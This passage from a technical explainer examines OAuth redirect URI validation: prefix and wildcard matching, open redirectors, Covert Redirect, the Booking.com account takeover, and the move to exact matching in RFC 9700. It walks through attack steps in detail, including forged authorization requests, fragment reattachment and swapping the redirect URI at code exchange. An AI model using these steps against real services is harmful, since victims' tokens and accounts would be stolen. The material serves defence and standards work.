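Innocenti and colleagues argue that these failures come from the OAuth standard and that a provider could follow it faithfully and still be vulnerable. The standard (Hardt, 2012) requires "simple string comparison" and refers to a section of the general standard for web addresses, *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, Fielding and Masinter, 2005). That section describes comparing two strings character by character until both end, two characters differ, or one string ends before the other. The researchers object that it doesn't state which of these outcomes counts as a match. On their reading, a provider could accept a longer address that begins with the registered one.

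This reading is strained. The passage they quote is about testing strings for equality, and strings of different lengths are not equal. They leave out the section's opening sentence, which says that two addresses are safely equivalent if their character strings are identical. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Dynamic Client Registration 1.0*, part of a login standard built on OAuth, cites the same section and says that the addresses "MUST exactly match".

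There is also little sign that GitHub misunderstood the standard. Its published rule allowed subdirectories, which is clearly different from string comparison. The paper cites an earlier survey, OAuch, in which only 34% of providers validated redirect URIs correctly, so many providers were evidently not following the rules, however they read them.

Some specialists shared the researchers' doubts. In the OpenID Foundation's *FAPI2*, a discussion about a stricter OAuth profile, a participant reports that a colleague was unsure whether OAuth is explicit enough and suggests requiring exact matching. In an older discussion, the OpenID Foundation's *Standard*, a participant asks whether "identical" addresses at the exchange must be the same string. OAuth's own wording also varies. The overview of the code flow, as quoted in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2014), requires only that the repeated address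 "matches" the earlier one, while the detailed rule requires identical values.

The researchers' case is stronger for the query than for the path. Hardt's standard recommends that developers register a complete address, but it also lets a provider register only the scheme, host and path and allow the query to vary. The string comparison rule applies only to complete addresses, so a provider that used the looser option could accept an extra `code` parameter without breaking the rule. The standard contains a general warning about malicious values but no instruction to check for this parameter.

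### Byte equality, reserved names and no sanitising

Innocenti and colleagues make three recommendations, which they want providers to apply both to the authorization request and to the exchange.

Providers should accept a redirect URI only if it is byte-for-byte identical to the one it is compared with. This blocks both attacks, since an attacker can't add anything to the path or the query.

Providers should also reserve OAuth parameter names such as `code` and `state` and reject any redirect URI that contains them. This adds little if the provider requires an exact byte match, because an attacker's extra parameter already makes the match fail. It is more useful for providers that still let the query vary, and it also catches such parameters when developers register them by mistake.

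Finally, providers should validate the redirect URI by accepting or rejecting it as it arrived. They should never sanitise it, which means changing a suspicious address, for instance by decoding characters or removing `..`, and then continuing with the result. If they do, the provider may check one version while the browser or the client acts on another. This advice conflicts with Hardt's standard, which says that servers must sanitise the values they receive, and names `redirect_uri` in particular.

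The same danger exists in host names, as Keycloak's trouble with decoded addresses showed, and GitHub has had several cases. In one, a researcher called filedescriptor encoded the host name three times. According to GitHub, the name passed its check against the registered host, but the redirect it sent still contained one layer of encoding. Internet Explorer followed that redirect to a different domain, which an attacker could register. GitHub attributes the flaw to a library that did not fully normalise the host name.

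GitHub's *OAuth redirect URI bypass* (2014) describes another difference in parsing, which affected clients on hosting services that let customers use any domain name. An attacker could use the same service to register the client's domain name with two extra dots at the end, and then receive the client's logins there. GitHub's *OAuth redirect URI bypass* (2016) describes a problem caused by Internet Explorer and Edge decoding certain characters in a redirect's host name. GitHub responded by restricting the characters allowed in the host name. This validation rejects an address without creating a second version that a browser could parse incorrectly.

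Requiring byte equality will break some clients. A client may put its query parameters in a different order at the exchange, or sit behind a proxy that rewrites addresses. The researchers accept that providers need to support such clients, but want permissive matching to be an insecure option that a developer has to turn on.

### GitHub's rule in 2026

When the paper appeared, only Microsoft had confirmed a fix. Innocenti and colleagues said in their conference talk that GitHub was working on one and that they were in contact with NAVER. The OpenID Foundation had added the attack to the tests it uses to certify login software. Innocenti writes in *Look at the source* that the researchers first made contact with the OAuth working group in February 2023. The working group's security guidance acknowledged their work that November.

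GitHub changed its published rule in August 2026. An OAuth app, GitHub's term for this kind of client, can now register up to ten redirect URIs, each with a setting called wildcard matching (GitHub, 2026). The address in the request must match the registered one exactly unless this setting is on, in which case GitHub also accepts subdirectories and subdomains. In the example from GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*, an app that registers `https://example.com/path` with wildcard matching on can also receive codes at `https://oauth.example.com/path/subdir/other`, but not at `https://example.com/bar` or on another port. Wildcard matching is broader than the rule Homakov quoted, which required the host to match exactly.

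GitHub calls wildcard matching a legacy behaviour and warns that attackers can abuse it if a site hosts user content. Its documentation advises developers to enable it only if they are certain that they control every possible subdomain and path. An earlier edition already recommended several exact addresses over a single one with wildcards.

The new setting is close to what Innocenti and colleagues proposed, except that existing apps don't have to opt in. According to GitHub's *About the user authorization callback URL*, every app that had a single redirect URI before 3 August 2026 still has wildcard matching on. This includes all older OAuth apps and some GitHub Apps, a newer type with finer permissions. GitHub did this to keep existing logins working, but the older apps stay exposed until their developers change the setting.

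The check at the exchange still depends on the client, because GitHub's documentation strongly recommends sending the redirect URI again and using PKCE but requires neither. Exact matching can also fail if it is implemented incorrectly. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-4296* (2026) describes a faulty regular expression in GitHub Enterprise Server, the self-hosted version, that could cause codes to be sent to an attacker's domain.

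### Ech0 and a check that stopped at the host

Prefix matching checks the path, but Ech0, a self-hosted open-source publishing program, ignored the path. Users can log in to Ech0 through an outside provider such as GitHub. Ech0 then sends the browser to a return address with its own one-time code. The web page exchanges this code for an access token and a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. An administrator lists the permitted return addresses.

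OSV's *Ech0's OAuth redirect URI validation ignores path component, enables exchange-code theft* (2026) explains that Ech0 compared only an address's scheme and host with this list, so an administrator who entered `https://myecho.example.com/dashboard` had in effect permitted every page on `myecho.example.com`. Ech0 also accepted any address at the start of the login, stored it in a signed `state` value, and checked it only after the user came back from the outside provider. The signature stopped anyone from changing the address later, but the attacker had already chosen it in the login link.

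An attacker could therefore have the code sent to any page on the permitted host and look for a leak there. The code was valid for up to 60 seconds, and anyone who had it could redeem it, whereas the attack on Gist needed a real client to do so.

According to the advisory, the code could leak through the `Referer` header, analytics scripts, or an open redirector. A leak through the `Referer` header is harder to achieve than the advisory suggests, because current browsers normally send other sites only the page's scheme and host. An attacker would need a page configured to send the full address, or permission to write an image tag that does. The published demonstration also covers only the start of the login, where Ech0 accepted even an address on a different host. That address would have failed the later check, and the advisory's account of the rest of the attack is an inference from the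 source code.

NVD's *CVE-2026-79662 Detail* lists versions up to 4.5.6 as vulnerable and 4.7.3 as fixed. The advisory recommends exact matching, but the code it proposes compares only the scheme, host and path, so an attacker could still add a second `code` parameter to the query. The code also uses a path that a Go library has already decoded, so an address with an encoded slash would match a registered address with an ordinary slash.

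## Open redirects on a permitted site

The redirect URI check controls only the first address the authorization server sends the browser to. The page at that address can redirect the browser to another site, and the credential may be sent along. The last step of the NAVER takeover worked this way, using an open redirector on the client's own site.

Lodderstedt and colleagues define an open redirector as an endpoint on a web server that forwards the browser to any address it finds in a query parameter. A site may use one to show a message before the user leaves for another site, or to return users to the page they wanted after a login prompt. On its own, an open redirector mostly helps with phishing, because a link to the attacker's site can begin with a domain name the victim trusts. Logins through an outside provider can turn this normally low-risk flaw into a critical one, according to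 *Third party auth token theft the big picture*, a guide by the security company LevelBlue.

### From the permitted page to the attacker

Lodderstedt and colleagues work through an attack on a client that has registered this pattern:

```
https://client.somesite.example/cb?*
```

The pattern fixes the scheme, host and path but allows any query. The authorization server applies it correctly, but the page at `/cb` is also an open redirector, which forwards the browser to whatever address the `redirect_to` parameter contains.

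**The forged request.** The victim opens a page that the attacker controls, and the page sends the browser to the authorization server with this request:

```
GET /authorize?response_type=token
    &client_id=s6BhdRkqt3
    &state=9ad67f13
    &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fclient.somesite.example%2Fcb
     %3Fredirect_to%3Dhttps%3A%2F%2Fattacker.example%2F
Host: server.somesite.example
```

The response type `token` selects the implicit grant, so the server will put the access token itself in the redirect. (Lodderstedt and colleagues print an encoded `&` after `/cb`, but the pattern requires a question mark there.)

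**The permitted destination.** The redirect URI fits the pattern. Once the user approves, or at once if the server approves repeat logins automatically, the server answers:

```
HTTP/1.1 303 See Other
Location: https://client.somesite.example/cb
          ?redirect_to=https://attacker.example/
          #access_token=2YotnF
```

The browser requests the page from the client without sending the fragment.

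**The forwarding.** The page at `/cb` reads `redirect_to` and sends the browser on:

```
HTTP/1.1 303 See Other
Location: https://attacker.example/
```

Nothing in this response is secret. In the client's logs it looks like any other use of the redirector.

**The reattached fragment.** If the address in a `Location` header has no fragment, the browser attaches the fragment from the address it has just left. This behaviour is useful on ordinary websites, because a link to one part of a page still works after the page moves. Here it makes the browser open the following address, where the attacker's script reads the token:

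```
https://attacker.example/#access_token=2YotnF
```

Browsers do not carry the query across a redirect as they do the fragment, so an authorization code in the query stays behind unless the redirector copies its own query into the new address. But an attacker may be able to move the code into the fragment, because some authorization servers accept `response_mode=fragment` in the request. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that other grants are open to the same attack when they use that mode.

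Several defences can interrupt this attack, each at a different step.

| Step | Defence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes the request | The server accepts only requests whose origin and integrity it can verify | The attacker cannot produce a valid request |
| The server accepts the redirect URI | Exact matching | The added `redirect_to` makes the comparison fail |
| The server puts a token in the fragment | The server allows this client only the code flow | The attacker gets at most a code, and still has to redeem it |
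| The client forwards the browser | The client removes the redirector or limits its targets | The browser never reaches the attacker |
| The browser reattaches the fragment | The client adds a fragment such as `#_` to the `Location` address | The browser keeps `#_` and drops the token |

Lodderstedt and colleagues advise clients to use the code flow, but the authorization server must also refuse requests for a token, because the attacker sets `response_type` and can ask for one even if the client never does. Adding `#_` is easy, but the client must add it to every redirect that could lead off the site, and attackers can still use the redirector for phishing.

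The authorization server can itself act as an open redirect, because OAuth has it report most errors by redirecting the browser to the client. *OAuth 2.0 Security* (Bradley, 2015), an IETF draft, describes an attacker who registers a client and writes a faulty request for it, with a nonexistent scope, so that the server redirects the browser to the attacker's site. The attacker then writes a request for an honest client and gives the URL of the faulty request as the redirect URI. If the server accepts that URI, it sends the browser there with the honest client's token in the URL fragment, and the error redirect takes the token to the attacker. This works only if the honest client's registration covers an address on the authorization server's host, which a loose pattern could do where one company runs both under the same domain name.

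### Covert Redirect

In May 2014, Wang Jing, a doctoral student in mathematics at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, published attacks of this type under the name Covert Redirect. In Tetraph's *Covert redirect vulnerability related* (2014), he claimed that the flaw affected most major providers of OAuth and of OpenID, an older login standard, and named thirteen, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft, PayPal and GitHub. He wrote that a stolen Facebook token could reveal a user's email address, age and work history. If the user had granted wider permissions, the token could also let the attacker open the user's mailbox or operate the account.

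The story spread quickly, partly because it came soon after Heartbleed, a severe flaw in widely used encryption software. *Serious security flaw in OAuth and OpenID discovered* (Low and Rosenblatt, 2014), published by the news site CNET, reported that the victim saw a login window at the provider's real address, and that the browser went on to the attacker's site even if the victim refused access. OAuth normally redirects the browser after a refusal too, because that is how the authorization server reports the refusal to the client.

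Specialists quickly objected that the attack was not new. Sakimura, one of the designers of PKCE, wrote that people had known of it for at least six years as "open redirector". Hodges (2014), in *"Covert Redirect" vulnerability in OAuth, OpenID*, thought a 2012 paper on OpenID security by Sun, Hawkey and Beznosov had probably covered it, though he found CNET's article too vague to be sure. Jeremiah Grossman of WhiteHat Security told Low and Rosenblatt that he believed he had seen a very similar report before, and called the problem "a known WONTFIX", programmers' label for a bug nobody intends to fix. Tim Bray, who knew OAuth well, complained in *Security Farce* (2014) that he could hardly tell what Wang was claiming. Notes from an OpenID Foundation (2014) workshop that month use the word "purported" for the vulnerability.

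None of this shows that the attack failed. Grossman agreed with Wang's findings, and Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode told CNET that the issue looked very real. Symantec's *Covert redirect flaw OAuth not next Heartbleed* gives a better reason for calm. Covert Redirect required a susceptible client and a victim who took part, while an attacker could exploit Heartbleed just by sending requests to an unpatched server.

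#### Whose fault was it?

Wang thought the weakness was usually in the clients' websites, but that neither clients nor providers had much reason to fix it. A client would have to pay for the repair, and could argue that the provider's login page made the attack convincing. A provider could respond that the redirector was on the client's site. A provider that wanted to fix the problem would still need every client to cooperate.

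The replies Wang published fit this description fairly well. Microsoft investigated, concluded that the flaw was on a third party's domain, and advised him to report it there. Facebook said it understood the risks but could not fix the problem in the short term without forcing every application to use a whitelist of approved redirect addresses. Google said it was tracking the problem, and Weibo called it serious and said it would ask its developers to deal with it. Taobao closed his report without giving a reason, and Yahoo had still not replied months later.

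More than a month before Wang's post, LinkedIn engineer Shikha Sehgal published one asking developers who used OAuth 2.0 to register their redirect addresses by 11 April 2014. Nexus Decode's *Serious security flaw in OAuth, OpenID discovered* (2014), a copy of CNET's updated article, quotes her request. LinkedIn probably had fewer applications to move than Facebook, but its deadline shows that a large provider could require registration if it was willing to break the logins of developers who ignored the notice.

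Sakimura put the main responsibility on the client. He wrote that Covert Redirect was "not a protocol bug", because OAuth expects a client to ensure its redirect URI is not an open redirector. He said the client should preferably have no open redirectors at all, since they are harmful with any login system. He thought a provider could help protect users from a faulty client by matching the whole redirect URI exactly, including the query, but he did not consider this the provider's primary duty. LevelBlue also answered "not directly" when asked whether the provider was vulnerable, partly because many providers let websites limit the permitted destinations.

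Others blamed the provider. Symantec described a flaw in how service providers had implemented OAuth. *Security Considerations*, a chapter of an online OAuth guide, defines the attack as one that occurs when the authorization server doesn't require an exact match of the redirect URI, and refers readers to the OAuth community's advisory 2014-1 on Covert Redirect. In the blog post *Covert Redirect* (2014), a developer of another authorization server asked whether the attack wasn't already obsolete. His team had decided more than a year earlier to accept only the exact registered address, with "no sub URLs, no query strings."

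Sakimura also expected the client's `state` check to stop most attacks that reached a redirector. The check works if the callback page makes it before forwarding the browser, because the `state` value in a forged link won't match the victim's session. But in the implicit grant, `state` comes back in the fragment along with the token. A redirector that runs on the web server doesn't receive the fragment, so it forwards the browser without checking `state`.

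Either the client or the provider could have prevented the attack, but the provider's task was much smaller. A client with a loose registration had to keep redirectors off every page the rule covered, and keep checking as other teams added pages. A provider had to change one comparison, after which each client had to register its real callback addresses. Leaving prevention to clients worked only if they were careful, and eight years later a very large client of Facebook's was not careful enough.

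### Booking.com and the login through Facebook

*Traveling with OAuth* (Carmel, 2023) describes an attack that combined three faults and could take over accounts at the travel site Booking.com. Carmel found it while working for Salt Labs, the research team of Salt Security. The victim only had to click a link and either already have a Facebook login at Booking.com or approve one.

Booking.com had registered its origin (the scheme and host without a path) with Facebook. Facebook accepted redirect URIs with any path on that host and rejected those on other hosts. Carmel could therefore name any page on the site without using path confusion, so he looked for one that would forward the browser.

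He found it behind a link in the account dashboard for adding a display name. The link had a `state` parameter containing text in Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Decoded, it read:

```
{"mysettings_path":"/mysettings/personal","aid":"123"}
```

Booking.com sent the browser to whatever `mysettings_path` contained. Carmel replaced the path with a full address and encoded the text again:

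```
{"mysettings_path":"https://attacker.com/index.php","aid":"123"}
```

The page now forwarded the browser to `attacker.com`. Carmel assumed the link belonged to an internal login system at Booking.com, so this `state` was separate from the one in the Facebook login. The encoding hid the address, so a search of the site for parameters containing web addresses could easily have missed this redirector.

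#### Getting the code across

Carmel put the whole redirector link into the `redirect_uri` of a Facebook login request. Facebook accepted it, but the attack did not work yet because Booking.com used the code flow. Facebook therefore placed the code in the query, and the browser dropped the code when Booking.com forwarded the browser to `attacker.com`.

He then changed the response type in the link from `code` to `code,token`, so Facebook returned both the code and an access token in the URL fragment. Providers put tokens there to keep them out of web servers' logs, but the browser reattached the fragment to the attacker's address.

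The access token could already have given the attacker some of the victim's Facebook data. Carmel sought the code because he could use it to log in to Booking.com as the victim.

#### Satisfying the check at the exchange

Carmel tried to use the code by injecting it into a login under his own Facebook account. The login failed with the message "Invalid code". Booking.com's server had sent its normal callback address when exchanging the code, and Facebook rejected the code because that address did not match the redirect URI in the forged link.

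Carmel next examined Booking.com's mobile app with a decompiler and intercepted its traffic. When a user logged in through the app, it received the code and sent it to Booking.com's server in a request that also contained a `resultUri` field. The server used the value of this field as the redirect URI when it exchanged the code for a token.

The attacker could therefore log in through the app with their own account, intercept that request, and replace their code with the victim's and `resultUri` with the redirector link from the forged request. Booking.com then sent both values to Facebook, along with its client secret. Because the link matched the one in the forged request, Facebook accepted the code, and Booking.com logged the attacker in as the victim.

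Facebook compared the addresses correctly both times, but the comparison cannot detect a forged link if the client lets the attacker supply the second address too.

#### Reach and repair

The attack also worked on accounts that people had created with a Google login, because Booking.com matched a Facebook login to an existing account by email address. These victims might see Facebook's genuine request to share data with Booking.com, but would have little reason to suspect it. An attacker could have read or cancelled reservations, and could also have used the stolen account to log in to a sister company's site that accepted Booking.com logins.

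Salt Labs finished developing the attack on 21 November 2022 and sent Booking.com the technical details on 4 December. By 26 December Salt Labs could no longer reproduce the attack, and in January Booking.com confirmed that it had fixed the faults. The company said its investigation had found no compromise of its platform.

Carmel does not describe the changes in detail. He advises companies to register complete, fixed paths with Facebook, because an origin alone is too broad. He also advises them never to take the redirect URI for the exchange from user input. Either measure would have stopped the account takeover, but only registering the complete path would also have kept the code and the access token from reaching the attacker.

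The case weakens the argument for relying on clients. Booking.com had annual revenue of $16 billion and a program for outsiders to report flaws, but it still overlooked a redirector. Facebook did not require Booking.com to register the one page that should have received codes.

### What exact matching leaves open

A redirect URI check covers only the first recipient of a credential. After that, the credential's safety depends on what the recipient does with it. The same is true when a program follows redirects while carrying an API key. Exact matching greatly reduces how much of the recipient's site an attacker can use, though it doesn't make the site itself any safer.

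Sakimura distinguishes redirectors by where they are and what triggers them. The table applies this distinction to three matching rules.

| What forwards the browser | Exact matching | Query may vary | Only the origin must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The registered address exactly as it stands | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| The registered page, if the query names a target | Protected | Exposed | Exposed |
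| Another page on the same host | Protected | Protected | Exposed |

The example from Lodderstedt and colleagues belongs in the middle row, and Booking.com in the last. In both, the attacker had to put a target into the redirect URI, which exact matching forbids. Wang told CNET that there would be no room for attacks if every application kept to a whitelist. That is nearly right, but the attack in the top row would still work.

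A registered page can forward the browser to another site even if the redirect URI doesn't specify that site. Suppose the printing service moves to a new domain and sets its old callback to redirect every visitor there. If it later lets the new domain lapse while the old callback is still registered, whoever buys the domain receives the URL fragments from any logins that still use the old callback.

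The callback may also take its target from `state`, which the attacker sets and the authorization server returns unchanged. Some clients use `state` to remember which page the user was on before logging in. If the callback redirects the browser to that page without checking it, and copies its own query into the new address, it sends the authorization code there too. Exact matching does not detect this, because `state` is not part of the redirect URI. Lodderstedt and colleagues tell clients that depend on the contents of `state` to protect it against tampering, for instance by signing it or tying it to the browser session. Booking.com's redirector did not protect its `state` value this way.

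A page can also leak a credential to outside domains without redirecting the browser, as some callback pages did in tests by Innocenti and colleagues. The address, including the code, can remain in the browser's history, where someone with access to the device could find it.

Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore recommend that the callback page contain no third-party resources or external links. The page can also send the header `Referrer-Policy: no-referrer`, which tells the browser to omit the `Referer` header. The `form_post` response mode keeps the code out of the URL. If an attacker still redeems a code before the client does, the client's attempt is the second use of that code. The OAuth standard recommends that the authorization server then revoke every token it has issued for the code.

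## The move from flexible to exact matching

Attackers could exploit loose patterns, path prefixes and many open redirects because the authorization server accepted an address that differed from the registered one. The 2012 OAuth standard permitted some of these differences, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working group that maintains OAuth did not withdraw that permission until January 2025.

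The IETF publishes its finished texts as numbered documents called RFCs, in which certain capitalised words have fixed meanings. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a good reason, and MAY marks an option.

### What the 2012 standard left open

Under RFC 6749, Hardt's 2012 OAuth standard, an authorization server "SHOULD require the client to provide the complete redirection URI". If that was "not possible", the server could let the client vary the query part of the URI. The standard did not define "not possible", so a provider that merely found full registration inconvenient could also allow this.

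OpenID Connect, the login standard built on OAuth, began with a similar rule. An early draft, quoted on the OpenID Foundation's issue tracker, required only the "Scheme, Host, and Path segments" to match. In another issue, *clarify redirect_uris matching*, a participant warned that clients might not work with every server if some required an exact match and others allowed extra query parameters. The group settled on an exact match for everything except the query, but the finished standard required the query to match too.

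In 2013 the IETF published RFC 6819, a catalogue of threats to OAuth. A contributor to Red Hat's issue tracker read it as no longer allowing a redirect URI's query to vary, because of the security risk. *redircet_uri matching algorithm* (2015), a message on the working group's mailing list, called for servers always to enforce exact matching and clients always to expect it, since "anything else is asking for trouble." But the 2012 wording remained in force, and developers who preferred flexibility could still point to it.

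### Doorkeeper's reverted change

Doorkeeper is an open-source Ruby library for building authorization servers. In September 2021, the developer pluff proposed in *Fix redirect_uri validation with query params* (pluff, 2021) that Doorkeeper reject any redirect URI whose query parameters differed from the registered ones. A maintainer, nbulaj, agreed with pluff's reading of the standard and merged the change the next day. The change would have blocked the extra `code` parameter that Innocenti and colleagues used in their attack two years later.

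Doorkeeper released the change in version 5.5.3, and logins through a popular client library, omniauth-oauth2, stopped working. That library added the query from the authorization response to the address it repeated at the code exchange:

```
authorization request:  https://print.example/callback
code exchange:          https://print.example/callback?code=SpL4x&state=k7Qz
```

The old check had ignored differences in the query. One user, rmm5t, objected that a minor update should not break clients, even to follow the standard more closely. Another, menisy, quoted the 2012 passage that lets the query vary. On 5 October, 18 days after merging the change, nbulaj removed it in version 5.5.4 and explained that the OAuth documents gave different rules for comparing redirect URIs.

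The next day menisy worked out that the standard let the query vary between registration and the authorization request, but required the address at the token exchange to be identical to the one in that request. By this reading, omniauth-oauth2 was at fault. Doorkeeper used the same function for both comparisons, so the reversal also loosened the exchange check, which the standard didn't allow. In version 5.6.8, Doorkeeper checked the query against the registered one only if the registered address had a query, and ignored the order of the parameters.

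### The 2025 requirement

The working group began drafting its new security advice in 2017 and published it in January 2025 as RFC 9700, the best-practice document by Lodderstedt and colleagues. The RFC requires servers to "utilize exact string matching" when comparing a redirect URI with the registered ones.

The group moved to exact matching for two main reasons. Attackers were still exploiting weaknesses that RFC 6819 had already discussed, which Lodderstedt and colleagues took as a sign that implementers needed more specific instructions. Pattern matching was also difficult, and the group chose to remove the need for it rather than specify a safe pattern language.

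Exact matching also helps against the mix-up attack, in which a client that works with several authorization servers sends one server's code to another server that the attacker runs. To prevent this, the client can register a different callback with each server, such as `/callback/a` with server A and `/callback/b` with server B. If a login that began with B returns to `/callback/a`, the client can detect the mismatch. The defence fails if A accepts any path that begins with `/callback`, because an attacker can then make A send its code to `/callback/b`.

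#### After the 2023 study

Innocenti and colleagues had raised a doubt about "simple string comparison". The published RFC 9700 settles it by requiring the server to ensure that the two URIs "are equal".

Their conference talk also exposed a gap in the OpenID Foundation's certification tests. The author of *Certification*, a proposal on the foundation's issue tracker, looked at a recent test result and found that the test used an address next to the registered one, not below it:

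```
registered:        /test/a/JustPassMe/callback
existing test:     /test/a/JustPassMe/39Y8nOAX3K
proposed test:     /test/a/JustPassMe/callback/39Y8nOAX3K
```

Some servers accept any address that begins with the registered one. Such a server passes the existing test because it rejects the test address, but it would accept the proposed address and fail. The working group discussed the change on 2 October 2023 and encouraged it, although the proposal's author expected that some servers with deliberately loose rules might lose their certification.

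The author saw no clear way to test for an added `code` parameter, because no specification seemed to cover a registered address that already contained one. The OAuth 2.1 draft by Hardt and colleagues now covers this case by forbidding a redirect URI's query from containing any parameter that the authorization response uses. It also makes the comparison case-sensitive, with "no normalization applied". An earlier revision replaced the instruction to sanitise input with one to treat it as untrusted. The draft therefore has a counterpart to each of the 2023 study's three recommendations.

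OAuth 2.1 is not yet a standard. In September 2026 the draft by Hardt and colleagues was still a working group document, which the group planned to submit to the IETF's steering group in December. Version 17, from October 2026, would replace the 2012 standard if the IETF approves it. Another IETF draft, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (2025), proposes additions to RFC 9700 to cover newly discovered threats.

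### Port numbers on the user's own machine

RFC 9700 makes one exception to exact matching. A desktop program or command-line tool often has no public website to receive the code, so it starts a small web server on the user's machine for the duration of the login. It listens at a loopback address such as `127.0.0.1`, which always refers to the machine itself, and takes whichever port is free. The developer cannot know the port in advance:

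```
registered:  http://127.0.0.1/callback
requested:   http://127.0.0.1:51004/callback
```

When a native app uses a localhost redirect URI, the authorization server must accept any port, but the rest of the URI has to match exactly. A remote attacker gains little from this exception, because the browser delivers the code to the victim's own machine. RFC 9700 allows a redirect URI to use unencrypted `http` only in this case, since the request never leaves the device. Another program on the same machine could still listen on a port and receive a code, which is part of the risk that PKCE addresses. Hardt and colleagues advise the client to open its port only when the login starts and to close it once the response arrives.

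Implementers disagree about whether the exception covers the name `localhost`. RFC 9700 uses the term "localhost redirection URIs", but for details it refers to an older text on native apps, which uses numeric loopback addresses. As interpreted in the documentation for Attesto, an Elixir library, the exception allows a flexible port only for the numeric form, and a registered `localhost` address must still match exactly. The 2026 draft avoids the ambiguity by using the term "loopback addresses", and recommends that clients use the numeric form.

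Some clients register `localhost` anyway. Django OAuth Toolkit is a library that adds an authorization server to websites built with the Django framework. Its *Changelog* says that since version 3.4.0, from July 2026, administrators can extend the exception to `localhost`. The setting is off by default and is meant to support programs that pick a temporary port, such as the coding agent Claude Code.

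### Addresses that the client sends directly

A server may also accept an unregistered redirect URI if it can verify who wrote the request and that nobody has altered it. Lodderstedt and colleagues give two ways to do this, one of which is a pushed authorization request. The client sends the details of the login straight to the authorization server before it involves the browser, and authenticates itself:

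```
POST /par
Host: login.photos.example

client_id=print-shop
&client_secret=9fWm2
&redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fchange-418.preview.print.example%2Fcallback
&response_type=code
&code_challenge=Hc81v
&code_challenge_method=S256
```

The server stores these values and returns a single-use reference. The link in the browser then contains only the client identifier and the reference:

```
GET /authorize?client_id=print-shop&request_uri=urn%3Aexample%3AbX3
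Host: login.photos.example
```

An attacker can still send a victim a link, but cannot make the reference point to a different address without the client's secret. The printing service can therefore use each preview deployment's address without a wildcard. In the draft by Hardt and colleagues, the pushed request counts as registration at runtime, so the exact-matching rule still formally holds.

This allowance also kept a proposed exact-match rule out of FAPI2, the stricter OAuth profile, which requires pushed requests. A participant replied to the proposal on the OpenID Foundation's tracker that the formal security analysis of FAPI2 already covered clients that push arbitrary redirect URIs, and the group closed the issue.

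The protection depends on client authentication. A public client has no secret, so anyone can push a request in its name. A confidential client can also defeat the protection by copying an address from user input into the pushed request, as Booking.com's server did with `resultUri` when it exchanged the authorization code. The authorization server would then correctly authenticate the client, but an attacker would have chosen the destination.

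### What exact matching costs

RFC 9700 acknowledges that following it may stop existing clients and servers from working together, but it still recommends upgrading as soon as feasible.

#### Data that changes with each login

Clients that put changing data in the redirect URI have to move it elsewhere, usually to `state`. Suppose the printing service used to return users to the album they were viewing by requesting a redirect to `https://print.example/callback?album=summer`. With exact matching, it can register the address without the query, create a random `state` value for each login, and store the album's name under that value in the user's session. When `state` comes back, the service uses it to look up the album.

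If the data stays on the server, an attacker cannot change it in the link the way Carmel changed Booking.com's encoded `state`. Hardt and colleagues warn that browsers and servers restrict the length of an address, and that `state` should not contain sensitive information in readable form. Keeping the data on the server avoids both problems.

#### Many environments and customers

A team with separate test and live sites can register an address for each. It can also register each site as a separate client, so that an attacker who takes over an abandoned test host cannot use that host to collect codes issued to the live client.

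Exact matching gets harder as the number of addresses grows. *Certification* recounts an overheard description of a server that let clients add a customer identifier to the path because the only alternative was to register thousands of addresses. A script can register them, and pushed authorization requests can avoid the need to. Another option is a single callback that reads the customer from `state` and forwards the browser to the right site. Because that callback is a redirector, it has to choose from a fixed list of sites and should not pass the authorization code in the address.

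#### Old clients

Hardt and colleagues state that a client that relies on pattern matching will not work with a server that applies the OAuth 2.1 rules to it. A server can apply the old rules to some clients and the new rules to others, so a provider can move its clients one at a time. Clients have no standard way to signal which version they follow, so the provider has to record each client's version in its own configuration.

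In August 2026 Django OAuth Toolkit imposed exact matching on all clients, and like Doorkeeper it did so in a minor update, version 3.4.1. Before that, it had compared addresses part by part and missed four kinds of addition:

| What a request could add to `https://example.com/cb` | Why the old check missed it |
|---|---|
| A query, as in `/cb?extra=1` | It only required the registered parameters to be present |
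| A path parameter, as in `/cb;evil=1` | Python's address parser split it off, and the check compared only the rest of the path |
| A user name, as in `evil@example.com` | The check compared only the host name |
| A fragment, as in `/cb#x` | The parser split it off before the comparison |

The maintainers tell developers to register the full query, with its parameters in the same order, or to move changing data into `state`. They also made failed logins easier to diagnose with a server debug log that can show which part of an address differed. The person who made the request sees only an error, without the registered addresses. Exact matching remains in the notes for the next version, so the change has so far outlasted Doorkeeper's.

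Django OAuth Toolkit's maintainers have been more cautious about other parts of RFC 9700. According to the toolkit's *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice*, the settings that enforce those parts are off by default, and the maintainers plan to turn them on in version 4.0.

#### Upper and lower case

Even after this change, Django OAuth Toolkit ignores upper and lower case in the scheme and host. The maintainers cite the general standard for web addresses, which treats those parts as case-insensitive. An answer on Auth0's forum, *Are callback URLs case-sensitive?*, defends the same behaviour in Auth0's login service. But RFC 9700 cites that standard's section on simple string comparison instead. In October 2026, Hardt and colleagues made explicit that this comparison is case-sensitive, so the toolkit's matching is not exact under their wording.

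Ignoring case in host names probably helps users more than attackers. `PRINT.example` and `print.example` lead to the same machine, because the domain name system ignores case. A strict server can reject a legitimate login over a capital letter. Red Hat's *RH-SSO shows "Invalid parameter* describes such failures when an administrator registers a host name in capitals, and suggests registering it in lower case as a workaround.

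Ignoring case only in the host carries a risk because the server first has to find the host, and Keycloak's parser repeatedly got that wrong. The toolkit's parser was involved in two of the four gaps in the table. Comparing the complete strings avoids this risk but causes some logins to fail, which a developer can fix by correcting the registration.

### How many providers comply

Available measurements suggest that most providers did not fully validate redirect URIs before RFC 9700 appeared. The OAuch survey's 34% figure dates from 2022. In the 2023 tests by Innocenti and colleagues, only four of the 16 providers rejected both an altered path and an added `code` parameter. These figures are not directly comparable because the samples and tests differed.

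Neither figure shows how providers have responded to the 2025 requirement. GitHub and Django OAuth Toolkit both introduced exact matching in August 2026, 19 months after RFC 9700 appeared. Older apps on GitHub kept wildcard matching, so a test could still give different results for an old app and a new one.

### Defences for when matching fails

RFC 9700 also includes measures to limit the damage when a credential reaches the wrong address despite the check. They work at different stages of the login, and each misses cases that another has to cover.

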